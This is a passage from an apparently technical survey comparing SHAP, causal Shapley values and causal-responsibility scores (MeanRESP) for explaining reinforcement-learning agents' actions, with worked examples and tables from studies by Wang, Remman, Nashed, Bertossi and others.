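In the irrigation task, Wang and colleagues report that humidity scores higher under their method than under saliency because it also affects irrigation indirectly, through crop weight. This indirect effect should be small according to the equations in their appendix. In the state they explain, humidity changes irrigation at a rate of about 0.60 directly and below 0.06 through crop weight. A large gap between the methods would therefore suggest an error in the learned equations. Precipitation is a better argument for their method because it is not an input but still has an effect of about 0.42 on irrigation, through the 70% of humidity that it determines.

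The second case is a car that has to cover a fixed distance as fast as possible and stop at the end. It observes its velocity V, its distance from the start X and its distance to the end D. According to the description, it accelerates fully until D reaches a critical value and then brakes fully. (The formula printed for the policy has the inequality reversed, which would make the car brake first and accelerate near the obstacle.) The policy depends only on D, and saliency gives X a score of zero throughout. Wang and colleagues assume that X causes D, and their method gives X and D the same score, which peaks at 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, when the car switches from accelerating to braking.

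The score SHAP would give X depends on the version. Marginal SHAP gives X zero and assigns the action's whole difference from its average to D. Conditional SHAP and causal Shapley values each split that difference equally between X and D, and the asymmetric version with X first assigns all of it to X. All versions would give some feature a non-zero score long before step 303, because full acceleration already differs from the average action.

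The score for X depends entirely on the arrow from X to D. X and D add up to the total distance at every step, so each can be calculated from the other, and no one could tell from a driving record which way the arrow points. Wang and colleagues argue that the car's position is the source of the measurement of D, which is reasonable if D comes from a sensor. If the arrow were reversed, their method would give X a score of zero.

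#### When do these scores match SHAP?

Wang and colleagues give three conditions that together make their score for a feature equal its saliency: the feature causes no other feature, the policy is deterministic, and there are no hidden noise variables. The first condition matters most. The car's speed scores 3 under both methods even though its equation contains noise. In their lunar lander experiment, the two methods differed only for the position and angle, the features that also influence whether the legs touch the ground.

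Meeting these three conditions doesn't guarantee agreement with SHAP. If slope and speed were independent, all three could hold, and the scores would be 1 and 3 in every state. Marginal SHAP multiplies the policy's slope for each feature by that feature's distance from its mean. This gives (1, 6) in state (1, 2), which preserves the ranking, but (6, 3) in state (6, 1), which reverses it. For a linear policy, multiplying each signed slope by that distance matches marginal SHAP exactly. Other policies need a further condition, because the effect of a small step can differ from an average over the background data even when features are independent, as with the blackjack hand.

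When features cause one another, we should expect disagreement with marginal SHAP. In the chain, Wang and colleagues would rank the slope first and Kernel SHAP would rank the speed first, and neither ranking would be wrong.

### A robot arm and a lever

Remman and colleagues compared Kernel SHAP with causal Shapley values on their lever-moving robot arm. The arm has to move the lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. The state has eight features: three joint angles, the two distances from the gripper to the lever, the opening of the gripper, and the lever's current and target angles. The agent sets the movement of the three joints and whether the gripper opens or closes.

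They put the features in this causal order:

1. the target angle
2. the three joint angles
3. the gripper opening and the two distances
4. the lever's current angle

They assumed that features within a group influence each other and have no hidden common cause. They picked three moments from 15 test episodes, when the arm pushes, grasps and pulls the lever.

The main difference each time was that causal Shapley values generally gave more credit to the joint angles, while Kernel SHAP gave more to the two distances. In the pull, the distances received over half of the total Kernel SHAP magnitude for three of the four actions. In the grasp, however, one joint angle scored about the same under both methods, and another scored higher under Kernel SHAP for one action.

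For the grasp, the lever's current angle had the lowest causal Shapley values overall, although an agent presumably needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. Remman and colleagues call this curious and suggest that the method moved credit from the lever's angle to the features above it. The speed in the chain loses credit in the same way.

Remman and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge can bring explanations closer to human intuition. They have little evidence for this, since they examined only three moments, tested no users and had no correct scores to compare with. The shift towards the joint angles also follows largely from placing them first. This shift shows that the choice of method matters for a real agent, but not which scores are right.

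They name two faults in the ordering. The target angle has no causal link to the other features, but the software requires it to have a place in the ordering. They put it first and expected its estimated indirect effect to be close to zero, and its scores were similar under both methods. The ordering also implies that the joint angles affect the gripper opening, which isn't necessarily true. They suggest letting users set individual links to zero. Even then, one fixed ordering would have to cover the whole episode, although the joints affect the lever's angle only while the arm is touching it.

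### Who supplies the causal graph?

All these methods need causal knowledge that the policy and the background data don't contain. For example, we can keep the chain's policy, state, and joint distribution of X₁ and X₂, and change only why the two features are correlated.

| Source of the correlation | Causal Shapley value of X₁ | Causal Shapley value of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 4 | 3 |
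| X₂ causes X₁ | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| A common cause | 1 | 6 |
| Each influences the other | 3.6 | 3.4 |

We can use common sense to pick the first row for slope and speed, but we may not be able to for two sensor readings. More recordings of these two features would not help, because all four rows imply the same data.

With Heskes and colleagues' method, the user needs to know only a partial order of the features and, for each group of features at the same place in that order, whether their correlation comes from a common cause or from mutual influence. The *shapr* package requires the same information. But the choice between common cause and mutual influence can change the top-ranked feature, as it does between the third and fourth rows of the table, which differ only in that choice.

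*Causal SHAP* (2025) instead learns the graph with the PC algorithm, which infers arrows from patterns of statistical independence. It then samples missing features according to the learned graph, weights the attributions by the strength of the causal paths from each feature to the output, and normalises the result. With only two correlated features, there is no independence pattern to use, so the algorithm can't determine the arrow's direction. Larger sets of features often provide more evidence, though the direction of some arrows may remain undetermined.

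Some errors in the causal graph do little harm to the scores. Michiels and colleagues removed, added and reversed arrows in their benchmark. Removing or reversing arrows made their method perform worse, but adding them had almost no effect, because the learned equations can assign a false link a strength near zero. Hidden common causes were harder to handle and biased the sizes of the scores. Asymmetric Shapley values are not robust to extra arrows, as the braking agent showed. Frye and colleagues advise users to have an expert verify any causal information before using it.

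A more basic problem with the graph for agents is that, in the standard model of an agent's task, the previous state and action determine the next state, so features at the same moment don't cause one another. Wang and colleagues concede this but reply that changing one feature alone can produce an invalid state, so the related features should change with it. That is a good reason to avoid impossible states, but it doesn't show which of two related features is the cause. If the features at one moment are correlated only through common causes in the previous moment, causal Shapley values equal marginal SHAP. On this view, an agent's slope–speed arrow should run from the slope at one step to the speed at the next.

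Wang and colleagues can also handle such arrows by linking copies of the graph for successive steps. In blackjack, they traced how earlier states and actions affected the agent's fourth decision. Actions mattered less the further back they were, while the dealer's card mattered about equally at every step. But in the lever task, changing the joint angles changes the distances at the same instant, so an arrow within one moment is easier to defend.

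### Questions about the world and questions about the policy

Even with a correct graph, giving credit to upstream features may not tell users what they want to know. Suppose a technician suspects that the car's slope sensor is faulty. If it reads 0 instead of 1, the road and the speed stay the same and the braking force falls by 1, which is the marginal SHAP value. If a road engineer levels the road, the car also slows down, and the braking force falls by 7. The causal Shapley value of 4 matches neither result. It divides credit between features, so someone who wants to predict the result of a change should use the direct or total effect instead.

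In the collision-avoidance example, a developer who sees a high score for X, the distance from the start, might install a better sensor for it even though the policy never reads X. Michiels and colleagues describe causal Shapley values, conditional SHAP and their own method as true to the data rather than to the model. They add that their method is not meant for debugging a model's idiosyncratic behaviour.

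*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) explains a real outcome Y instead of a model's output, using the payoff E[Y | do(S = s)]. Earlier work on this payoff derived a separate formula for each coalition and trained models for its terms. The 2025 method trains one causal model of all the variables, checks for each coalition whether the graph and the data determine this expectation, and computes it from the model. If Y is the agent's action and the policy is one of the causal model's equations, this is the same game that causal Shapley values use. If Y is a collision, the scores describe what causes collisions, which may include features the agent ignored.

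Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example where the two kinds of question have different answers. A patient's blood glucose rises with diabetes and also with the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast. A model that predicts diabetes from glucose and carbohydrates should lower its estimate after a large breakfast, because the food accounts for some of the glucose. High carbohydrate values therefore get negative scores. Martin and Haufe consider this misleading, since eating a large breakfast does not protect against diabetes. They observe the feature being scored but set the others by intervention, so carbohydrates get a score of zero.

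A score of zero correctly describes carbohydrates' effect on the disease, but not their effect on the model, which does respond to them. They also report that causal Shapley values still give carbohydrates a negative score, and they count this as a failure, but that score is correct for the model's output. This problem does not arise when explaining an agent's action, because the action can't cause the features it is based on. It can arise when an agent estimates something hidden from signs that the hidden thing produces, such as when it infers whether a pedestrian is standing behind a parked truck from signs of the pedestrian.

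## How is a cause's responsibility related to its Shapley value?

Another way to score features is to find which facts about the state were actual causes of the action, then grade each cause by its responsibility. Nashed and colleagues (2025) derive a correct formula for average responsibility that differs from Shapley's by a single factor. However, they wrongly conclude that a feature's responsibility can never exceed its Shapley value. It can, even for some very simple policies.

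### Weak causes, actual causes and witnesses

Suppose a car brakes if the light is red, or if an obstacle is near and the car is moving fast. All three conditions hold. The car would still brake without any one of them, so the causes are redundant, as in the rock-throwing example. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl handle such cases by checking whether the outcome depends on a cause under a contingency, meaning some change to other variables.

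Let X be a set of variables with current values x. In the updated version of their theory, X = x is a weak cause of an event if both actually occurred and there is a witness set W of other variables, with values w, that passes two tests.

- Necessity: with W set to w, changing X to some other value x′ prevents the event.
- Sufficiency: with X left at x, the event still occurs when W, or any part of W, is set to w.

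An actual cause is a weak cause that contains no smaller weak cause. (The sufficiency test also holds some remaining variables at their actual values. This makes no difference when the variables are inputs to a policy and do not influence one another.)

The near obstacle is a weak cause of the car's braking, with the light as its witness. When the light is green, the car brakes if the obstacle is near but not if it is far. The red light is also a weak cause, with a low speed as its witness. The light and the obstacle together are a weak cause that needs no witness, because changing both stops the braking. But they are not an actual cause, since each is a weak cause alone.

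The words "any part of W" matter when several other features have to change. Suppose the light is red and the obstacle is near, but the speed is low. The obstacle played no part in the braking. Yet if we turn the light green and raise the speed, the car brakes for a near obstacle and not for a far one. Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition requires sufficiency only for the whole witness set, so the near obstacle counts as a cause. The updated 2005 definition also requires the near obstacle to be sufficient when only the light turns green. The speed is then still low and the car doesn't brake, so the obstacle is not a cause.

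Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restricts contingencies further by allowing other variables to be held only at the values they actually had. When all three conditions hold, the causes of the braking are two pairs, the light with the obstacle and the light with the speed. Each feature is then part of a cause, but none is a cause by itself. Halpern proves that the three definitions agree about any single fact without which the event would not have happened. Nashed and colleagues implement only the first two definitions.

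### From causes to scores

The definitions so far only determine whether X is a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility. If k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the event depends on X, the responsibility of X is 1/(1 + k). If X is not a cause, its responsibility is 0. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before the result depends on any one supporter's vote, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1. These degrees add up to 6, because responsibility, unlike a Shapley value, isn't a share of a fixed total.

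Nashed and colleagues write the degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + |W|), where |W| is the size of the witness set. Chockler and Halpern count only the variables that change, so the two formulas can differ when some variables in the witness set keep their current values. The formulas agree for the smallest witness set in a policy with separate inputs.

A degree of responsibility based only on the smallest witness loses information. In the state where all three of the car's conditions hold, each feature needs one other change, so each has responsibility 1/2. But the light matters if either of the other two features changes, while the obstacle matters only if the light changes. If each feature takes its two values equally often and independently, the light's SHAP value for braking is 5/24 and the other two features get 2/24 each. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021)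 discusses a case with the same structure. Players 1 and 3 can bring about a result together, and so can players 2 and 3. All three have a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both coalitions. The paper's own score, based on the Shapley value, takes every such coalition into account.

Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, adapt responsibility to features with many possible values. They start with a score called COUNTER, the current output minus its average when one feature is redrawn and the others stay fixed. In their example, a bank refuses Alice a loan. One earlier customer, identical except for being born in Luxembourg, was given one. Alice's birthplace is a cause in the strict sense, but it gets a very small COUNTER score because most customers who differ from her only in birthplace were also refused.

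If COUNTER is zero, Bertossi and colleagues change other features too. They look for the smallest set Γ of other features that can be changed without altering the outcome and that makes the feature matter. The score, called RESP, is then

RESP = [L(e′) − average L after redrawing the feature in e′] / (1 + |Γ|),

where L is the classifier's output, 1 for the outcome to be explained and 0 otherwise, and e′ is the input with Γ changed. If several settings of Γ work, they take the highest score. For the original braking agent, which brakes only when the obstacle is near and the speed is high, each feature has a RESP of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. In the red-light example, each of the three features has a RESP of (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4, so the ties remain.

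Bertossi and colleagues also prove a first link between COUNTER and SHAP. In Shapley's formula, the term in which all the other features are already known equals COUNTER divided by the number of features. For the braking agent, this term is (1/2)/2 = 1/4. The remaining 1/8 of each feature's SHAP value of 3/8 comes from the order in which that feature becomes known first. They conclude that RESP and SHAP are somewhat correlated but quite different.

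### MeanRESP step by step

MeanRESP, the algorithm of Nashed and colleagues, averages over many witness sets instead of using only the smallest. It uses the three-layer causal graph described earlier, from features to state to action. Rewards, transition probabilities and the policy stay fixed. The event to explain is the agent's current action.

1. Choose a set X of features to score.
2. Choose a witness size β, from zero up to the number of remaining features.
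3. Choose a witness set W of that size and values w for its features.
4. Test sufficiency. Leave X unchanged and set W, and every part of W, to w. If the action changes in any of these cases, the witness contributes nothing.
5. Test necessity. Keep W at w and try the other values of X. The witness contributes the share of X's possible values that change the action.
6. Average the contributions over all witnesses of size β, including those that contributed nothing, and divide by 1 + β.

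The algorithm repeats this for every set X and every size β. X is a weak cause, and has a score above zero, exactly when at least one witness passes both tests.

The paper is less clear about how to combine the scores for different witness sizes. The text describes counting all sizes, but the main algorithm as printed stops at the first size with a positive score. A generalised version adds the scores, and the derivation of the link to Shapley values averages them. For the near obstacle in the original braking example, stopping at the first positive score gives 0.5, adding gives 0.625 and averaging gives 0.3125. Only the average is below the obstacle's SHAP value of 0.375, so any comparison with SHAP should specify the procedure. From here on, responsibility means the average over all sizes unless otherwise stated.

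Averaging over witnesses also breaks the tie in the red-light example. The light's responsibility is 12/144, while the obstacle and the speed have 5/144 each. Their SHAP values are in the same order.

### Responsibility as a discounted Shapley value

Let X be a single feature out of n. Write φ(x, w) = 1 if the agent keeps its current action when X has its current value and the witness features have the values w, and 0 otherwise. Define φ(x′, w) the same way for a replacement value x′. Now draw β uniformly from 0 to n − 1, then a witness set of that size, and then w and x′ uniformly from the features' possible values. Under the original definition of a cause, the responsibility of X is

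ρ = average of [φ(x, w) / (1 + β)] × [φ(x, w) − φ(x′, w)].

The factor φ(x, w) tests sufficiency and sets the whole term to zero if changing the witness alone changes the action. The second bracket tests necessity and equals 1 when changing the witness leaves the action unchanged but the replacement x′ changes it. The updated definition also requires that changing any part of the witness leaves the action unchanged.

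If we remove the factor φ(x, w)/(1 + β), the average that remains is the Shapley value. To see this, let C be the set of features outside both X and W, which keep their current values. These are the known features in a SHAP calculation. The average of φ(x, w) over w is the payoff of C with X added, and the average of φ(x′, w) is the payoff of C alone. The average second bracket is therefore the marginal contribution of X to C. Drawing a size uniformly, and then a set of that size, gives each C the probability

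(1/n) × |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / (n − 1)! = |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!,

which is its weight in Shapley's formula.

Responsibility is therefore a Shapley value with two changes. It counts a difference only when changing the witness alone leaves the action unchanged, and it divides the remaining differences by one plus the size of the witness set. Both calculations must use the same replacement values. The uniform draws here correspond to marginal SHAP with background data in which all combinations of values are equally common. SHAP values based on an agent's recorded states usually come from a different distribution, so the formula may not relate them to responsibility.

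The near obstacle in the original braking example has three witness settings. The agent brakes now, with the obstacle near and the speed high.

| Witness | φ with the obstacle near | Average φ with the obstacle redrawn | Shapley difference | Responsibility term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Speed, set to high | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Speed, set to low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

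The two settings with the speed as witness average 1/4 for the Shapley value and 1/8 for responsibility. Averaging each with the first row gives

Shapley value = (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 0.375

responsibility = (1/2 + 1/8)/2 = 0.3125.

In the second row, the speed is already high, so setting it to high changes nothing. MeanRESP still halves the contribution, because it divides by the size of the witness set. If it divided by one plus the number of features that changed, as Chockler and Halpern do, this row would contribute 1/2 and the obstacle's responsibility would be exactly 0.375. The choice of divisor accounts for the whole gap between the two scores in this example.

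With the discount, responsibility also no longer satisfies efficiency. The two Shapley values add up to 0.75, the difference between the current output and the average output, but the two responsibilities add up to 0.625.

### Is the Shapley value always an upper bound?

Nashed and colleagues prove that the exact Shapley value of a single feature is always at least as large as its exact responsibility (Proposition 2.5). This follows because the formula for responsibility is the Shapley value formula with the additional factor φ(x, w)/(1 + β), which lies between 0 and 1.

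This is valid when every difference is positive or zero, but it can fail when some are negative, because the factor multiplies each difference before the averaging, and multiplying a negative number by a factor below 1 makes it larger. Negative differences occur when φ(x, w) = 0 and φ(x′, w) = 1, which means that changing the witness alters the action and changing X as well restores it. These cases add nothing to responsibility but lower the Shapley value.

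For example, suppose a robot drives straight only when its left and right sensors give the same reading, either 0 or 1. Both now read 1. The left sensor has the following scores.

| Witness | φ with the left sensor at 1 | Average φ with the left sensor redrawn | Shapley difference | Responsibility term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Right sensor, set to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
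| Right sensor, set to 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

In the last row, the sensors disagree and the robot turns. Changing the left reading to 0 would make it drive straight again, so its current reading of 1 works against the action. The second and third rows cancel in the Shapley value but not in responsibility:

Shapley value = (1/2 + 0)/2 = 0.25

responsibility = (1/2 + 1/8)/2 = 0.3125.

The responsibility is the same as in the braking example, but the Shapley value has fallen below it, which contradicts the proposition.

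This can also happen when a policy doesn't compare its inputs. Suppose an agent rates the danger from an obstacle and the danger from its own speed, each as 0, 1 or 2, and brakes when the ratings add up to at least 2. Both are 1 now. If the speed rating falls to 0, the agent stops braking, but an obstacle rating of 2 would make it brake again. The obstacle's Shapley value is 1/6, or about 0.167, and its responsibility is 7/36, or about 0.194. More danger always favours braking here, but the bound still fails because the current rating of 1 is not the most favourable value.

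The original braking agent also violates the bound in a state with a near obstacle and a low speed, where it doesn't brake. The near obstacle's SHAP value for braking is +1/8, as before, so its value for the event "same action as now" is −1/8. Its responsibility is zero, because no witness passes both tests, and zero is larger than −1/8. The near obstacle also fails the obvious test for a cause, so responsibility agrees with that test here.

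The proof does hold if there are no negative differences, meaning that whenever changing other features alters the action, also changing X never restores it. For a threshold policy like the one above, this is always true if X already has the value most favourable to the current action. The braking agent's two binary features satisfy the condition when the agent brakes, but features with a range of values, such as speed and distance, will often violate it.

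A violation does not always break the bound. The Shapley value minus responsibility equals the amount the discount removes from the positive differences, minus the average size of the negative ones. For the two sensors, this is 1/16 − 1/8 = −1/16. If the negative differences had averaged less than 1/16, the bound would have held. Under the updated definition, the extra sufficiency tests can remove some positive differences, which lowers responsibility further.

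Even where the bound holds, it limits each feature's responsibility separately and does not determine how the features rank. A high responsibility then implies a high Shapley value, but a high Shapley value may come mostly from large witness sets, which count for less in responsibility.

### Scores for sets, rewards and transitions

SHAP scores each feature separately, but MeanRESP can score a set X of any size. For example, suppose the earlier agent, which brakes for a near obstacle or a red light, meets both. Each fact alone has a responsibility of 1/16, while the pair has 1/4, because one of its four possible combinations of values stops the braking without any witness. A user can tell from the pair's score what would have to change together.

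Nashed and colleagues suggest keeping only actual causes in an explanation and find this filter helpful. However, Chockler and Halpern report that an actual cause always consists of a single variable under the original definition, so the filter would remove every larger set and its score. Larger sets are therefore mainly useful as weak causes.

Rewards and transition probabilities can also be causes. For these, Nashed and colleagues build a second causal model from the equations that an agent solves to plan its actions. The algorithm keeps the state fixed, changes a reward or a transition probability, solves for the policy again and checks whether the action is still the same. SHAP on a trained policy cannot test these causes, because they are not inputs to the policy.

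They demonstrate this with a simulated robot that can go left or right at a junction and has four possible goals with different rewards. In one version, going left leads to a reward of 80 whatever happens. Going right leads to 100 with probability 0.01 and to 70 otherwise. The robot goes left, and the only cause among the transition probabilities is the 0.01, with a responsibility of 0.66. We can check this figure by hand. Ignoring small costs along the way, going right becomes better when

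100p + 70(1 − p) > 80,

which means p > 1/3. This covers two thirds of the possible values of p, which matches the reported score. It also indicates that the score comes from the version of MeanRESP that stops at the smallest witness. With one other transition probability as a possible witness, averaging over both sizes would give about (2/3 + 1/3)/2 = 0.5.

Another pair of scenarios exposes a badly chosen reward. When the reward for a repair is −1, two of the goal rewards are causes of the robot's going left, with responsibilities of 0.55 and 0.30. When the repair reward is 2, the goal reward with responsibility 0.30 stops being a cause, because the robot would keep making repairs forever instead of going to that goal. This could show a designer that the repair reward needs to change, which feature scores alone might not reveal.

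These scores depend on the range of values the analyst allows. Nashed and colleagues limited rewards to between −100 and 100. One goal already had a reward of 100, so it could not be raised further. With a wider range, that reward could count as a cause even if nothing about the robot changed.

They also had about 200 people watch clips of simulated highway driving and rank seven explanations of each. Explanations based on features of the current state or of likely future states ranked highest. Those based on rewards and transitions ranked below even an older feature-based method that uses no formal causal analysis. None of the seven used SHAP, so the study doesn't show that people prefer responsibility to SHAP. It does suggest that explanations based on rewards and transitions may be more useful to designers than to passengers.

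This advantage over SHAP also disappears for many trained agents. Nashed and colleagues point out that a neural network policy does not expose its model of the world in a form people can interpret. For such agents, MeanRESP can score only the input features, as SHAP does.

### The cost of checking witnesses

Exact MeanRESP takes a lot of computation because it varies both which features are in the witness set and what values they take. Suppose an agent has eight features that each take ten values. When scoring one feature, each of the other seven is either outside the witness set or takes one of ten values, which gives 11⁷, or about 19.5 million, witness settings. The updated definition requires further tests on the parts of each witness. The exact marginal SHAP calculation described earlier needs only about 25,600 runs for all eight features together. Much of this difference arises because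 SHAP uses a background sample in place of every possible value.

Nashed and colleagues found that the exact versions quickly became impractical as they added features or values, while the version that samples witnesses and replacement values at random remained efficient. A positive estimate from sampling proves that the feature is a weak cause, because the estimate rises above zero only if a sampled witness passes both tests. An estimate of zero may mean that sampling missed a cause, but the chance of missing one after m independent samples is at most (1 − ρ)ᵐ. For the near obstacle in the example with the obstacle or the red light, where ρ = 1/16, the chance that 100 samples all miss is below 0.2%.

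A positive SHAP value for the current action does not guarantee that the feature's current value is a cause of that action. It means that the feature's current value supports the action in some combination of inputs, but that combination may fail the sufficiency test. For example, when the light is red, an obstacle is near and the speed is low, the near obstacle has a SHAP value of +1/24 for braking, but it is not a cause of the braking under the updated definition.

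Stopping at the smallest witness takes much less computation. If changing a feature alone can change the outcome, RESP needs only one run per possible value of that feature. Bertossi and colleagues prove that exact SHAP values are hard to compute in general when features are drawn independently. Even for a classifier given by a simple logical formula, the problem is at least as hard as counting the inputs that satisfy the formula.

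RESP has a different weakness when the distribution contains only recorded cases. Scoring a feature requires cases that match the current one in almost every other feature, and these are rare. Bertossi and colleagues give an example with 30 features of ten values each and 10,000 records. Their formula gives a chance of at most about 0.0002 that a random new case gets any score, even with up to eight other features changed, though the paper prints a figure ten times smaller. They therefore computed RESP with independently drawn features and SHAP from the recorded cases. Differences between the two sets of scores can come from the distributions as well as the definitions.

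## How closely do Shapley and causal rankings match on trained models?

The formula linking responsibility to the Shapley value allows anything from identical to reversed rankings, so only measurements on trained models can show how well the two usually agree. Nashed and colleagues compared them on four simulated tasks. The methods mostly picked the same top features but often ranked features differently. Agreement was much weaker on two classifiers that Bertossi and colleagues explained with SHAP and RESP, their score based on the fewest other features that must change.

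### Four agents, 60 states each

The smallest task is blackjack, where the agent observes three features. In the taxi task, the agent observes four features and must pick up and drop off a passenger. The lunar lander task has eight features. In the highway simulator, the agent observes the positions and speeds of its own car and several others. For blackjack and the taxi, Nashed and colleagues used value iteration, which computes an optimal policy from the known rules of the task. For the other two, they used deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate Q-values.

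They drew 60 states from each task, in proportion to how often the agent visits them, and scored every feature in three ways. Two scores came from MeanRESP, one using Halpern and Pearl's original definition of a cause and one using the updated definition, which adds sufficiency tests for every part of a witness. The third was a Shapley value, estimated with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2014 sampling method. The table gives the average correlations. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves instead of ranks.

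| Task | Scores compared | Pearson | Kendall | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Original definition, Shapley | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| | Updated definition, Shapley | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| | Original, updated | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Lunar lander | Original definition, Shapley | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| | Updated definition, Shapley | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| | Original, updated | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
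| Taxi | Original definition, Shapley | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| | Updated definition, Shapley | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| | Original, updated | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Blackjack | Original definition, Shapley | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| | Updated definition, Shapley | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| | Original, updated | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Every correlation with the Shapley values is positive, and even the lowest, 0.33 for the taxi, is well above chance. With four features, the average Kendall correlation of 60 pairs of random rankings would usually fall within about 0.13 of zero.

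The lander's eight features form 28 pairs. If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.72 means the two methods order about four of those pairs differently, and 0.50 means they order seven differently. For the taxi, 0.33 means they disagree on two of six pairs.

### Which features reach the top of the list?

An explanation usually names only a few features, so Nashed and colleagues also compared the top k features in each ranking. They chose k = 7 for the highway, 4 for the lander, 2 for the taxi and 1 for blackjack. Their measure, the set difference, is the number of features that appear in only one of the two lists. Each replacement of one feature by another adds 2 to the count, so the maximum is 2k.

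The last column below gives the average for two random lists. The highway average is based on an assumed 20 features, the number that Mahmud, Nashed and colleagues used for the same simulator in *Estimating Causal Responsibility for Explaining Autonomous Behavior* (2023).

| Task | Original, Shapley | Updated, Shapley | Original, updated | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway (top 7 of 20) | 2.63 | 2.73 | 1.90 | 9.1 |
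| Lunar lander (top 4 of 8) | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 4.0 |
| Taxi (top 2 of 4) | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 2.0 |
| Blackjack (top 1 of 3) | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 1.3 |

Nashed and colleagues summarise this as an average difference of about 10–20% and call it substantial. The percentage makes sense only as a share of the maximum possible difference, 2k. On the highway, the difference is 2.63 out of 14, or 19%, so the Shapley list and the original-definition list share between five and six of their seven features. Dividing by 7 instead would double the figure to 38%.

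The Shapley and causal lists agree well compared with chance, differing by 6% to 30% as much as random lists would. The disagreement is still enough to matter to a user, because in blackjack, under the original definition, the single feature named as the reason would differ in roughly one state in six.

These conversions are approximate. Two lists of equal length always differ by an even number of features, so the totals should be even, but the blackjack averages of 0.35 and 0.08 over 60 states correspond to totals of 21 and 5. Some lists were probably shorter than k, perhaps because MeanRESP doesn't count a feature with zero responsibility as a cause.

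The figures also don't show how much of the agreement is specific to each state, because Nashed and colleagues didn't include a fixed ranking of the features for comparison.

### Two definitions of cause that disagree

In the taxi task, the two versions of MeanRESP have a Pearson correlation of 0.39 with each other. Both correlate more strongly with the Shapley values, at 0.71 and 0.41. For the lander, too, the original definition is closer to Shapley than to the updated definition on all three measures. The highway is the only task where the two versions of MeanRESP are each other's closest match on every measure.

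Nashed and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, but a small example shows how it can happen. The car brakes if the light is red, or if an obstacle is near and the car's speed is high. In this case, the light is red and the obstacle is near, but the speed is low. If the features are independent and each takes its two values equally often, the scores for braking are as follows.

| Feature | Shapley value | Original definition | Updated definition |
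|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.417 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| Near obstacle | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Low speed | −0.083 | 0 | 0 |

As before, the near obstacle is a cause under the original definition but not under the updated one, where it ties with the low speed at zero. The Shapley value ranks the features in the same order as the original definition, so their Kendall correlation is 1. The correlation between the two definitions is only 0.67 if a tied pair counts as zero.

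Ranking by absolute value would move the low speed above the obstacle in the Shapley ranking and reduce the correlation with the original definition to 0.33. Responsibility is never negative, so anyone who compares it with SHAP has to decide how to treat features that work against the action. Nashed and colleagues don't say how they treated them.

In the example, the Euclidean distance between the two causal scores is 0.014, and each is about 0.17 from the Shapley values. The pattern is the same in the four tasks, where the two causal scores were between 0.01 and 0.07 apart and each was between 0.22 and 0.29 from the Shapley values. By this measure the causal scores are almost identical, even for the taxi, where they correlate worst. This is largely because MeanRESP discounts larger witness sets, which keeps both sets of scores small and therefore close together, even when they rank the features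 differently.

The taxi result is a serious problem for validating SHAP against a single causal ranking. For the same agent and the same Shapley values, agreement is fairly good under the original definition and poor under the updated one. The updated definition gives the more sensible answer for the car above, but Nashed and colleagues treat the choice as open and implement both.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

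All three sets of scores were estimates. Nashed and colleagues took 10,000 samples for the Shapley values and 1,000 for MeanRESP, although they report that MeanRESP's results stopped changing much only after roughly 2,000 samples. They don't compare repeat runs of either method, so the highest agreement the test could have detected is unknown.

Another of their experiments suggests that noise affects the rankings more than the scores. For 60 lunar lander states, they compared sampled responsibilities with exact ones after every sample, up to 5,000. The Euclidean distance quickly fell towards zero, while the Spearman correlation stayed well below 1 for some time. They attribute this to many exact scores being close together, which lets a small error swap two features. Some of the reversed pairs in the four tasks may therefore be features whose scores hardly differ.

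As the number of samples grows, MeanRESP gets the top of a ranking right before the rest. Nashed and colleagues trained a classifier on the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, with 16 votes as features, and looked for the votes most responsible for one classification. After 10 samples, MeanRESP had the first two votes right and the next three wrong. After 95 samples, all five were in the correct order. For a highway state in the 2023 chapter, MeanRESP needed more samples. It found four of the top five features after 50, had the first three in order by 500, and matched the whole list by 2,000.

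Mahmud and colleagues also found that the Shapley estimates had 10% to 70% more error than either version of MeanRESP for the same number of samples. But they measured error as a Euclidean distance, which favours the method with smaller scores. Dividing each error by the typical size of the scores would have been a fairer test.

Their chapter also compared top features earlier, using 100 states from each of three tasks. In all three, the two causal definitions disagreed less with each other than with Shapley. The later study found the opposite for the taxi and blackjack. The chapter used the top feature for the taxi and the top two for blackjack, while the later study used the top two for the taxi and the top one for blackjack. With so few features, changing k by one can apparently change which methods look most alike.

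Neither study has a correct ranking to compare with, and Nashed and colleagues warn that a higher correlation is not a better result. They tested only one Shapley estimator and don't specify its background data. The lever experiment suggests that conditional SHAP or causal Shapley values could have given different correlations. The comparison also covers only state features, not rewards or transition probabilities.

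### Credit risk: three rankings of one model

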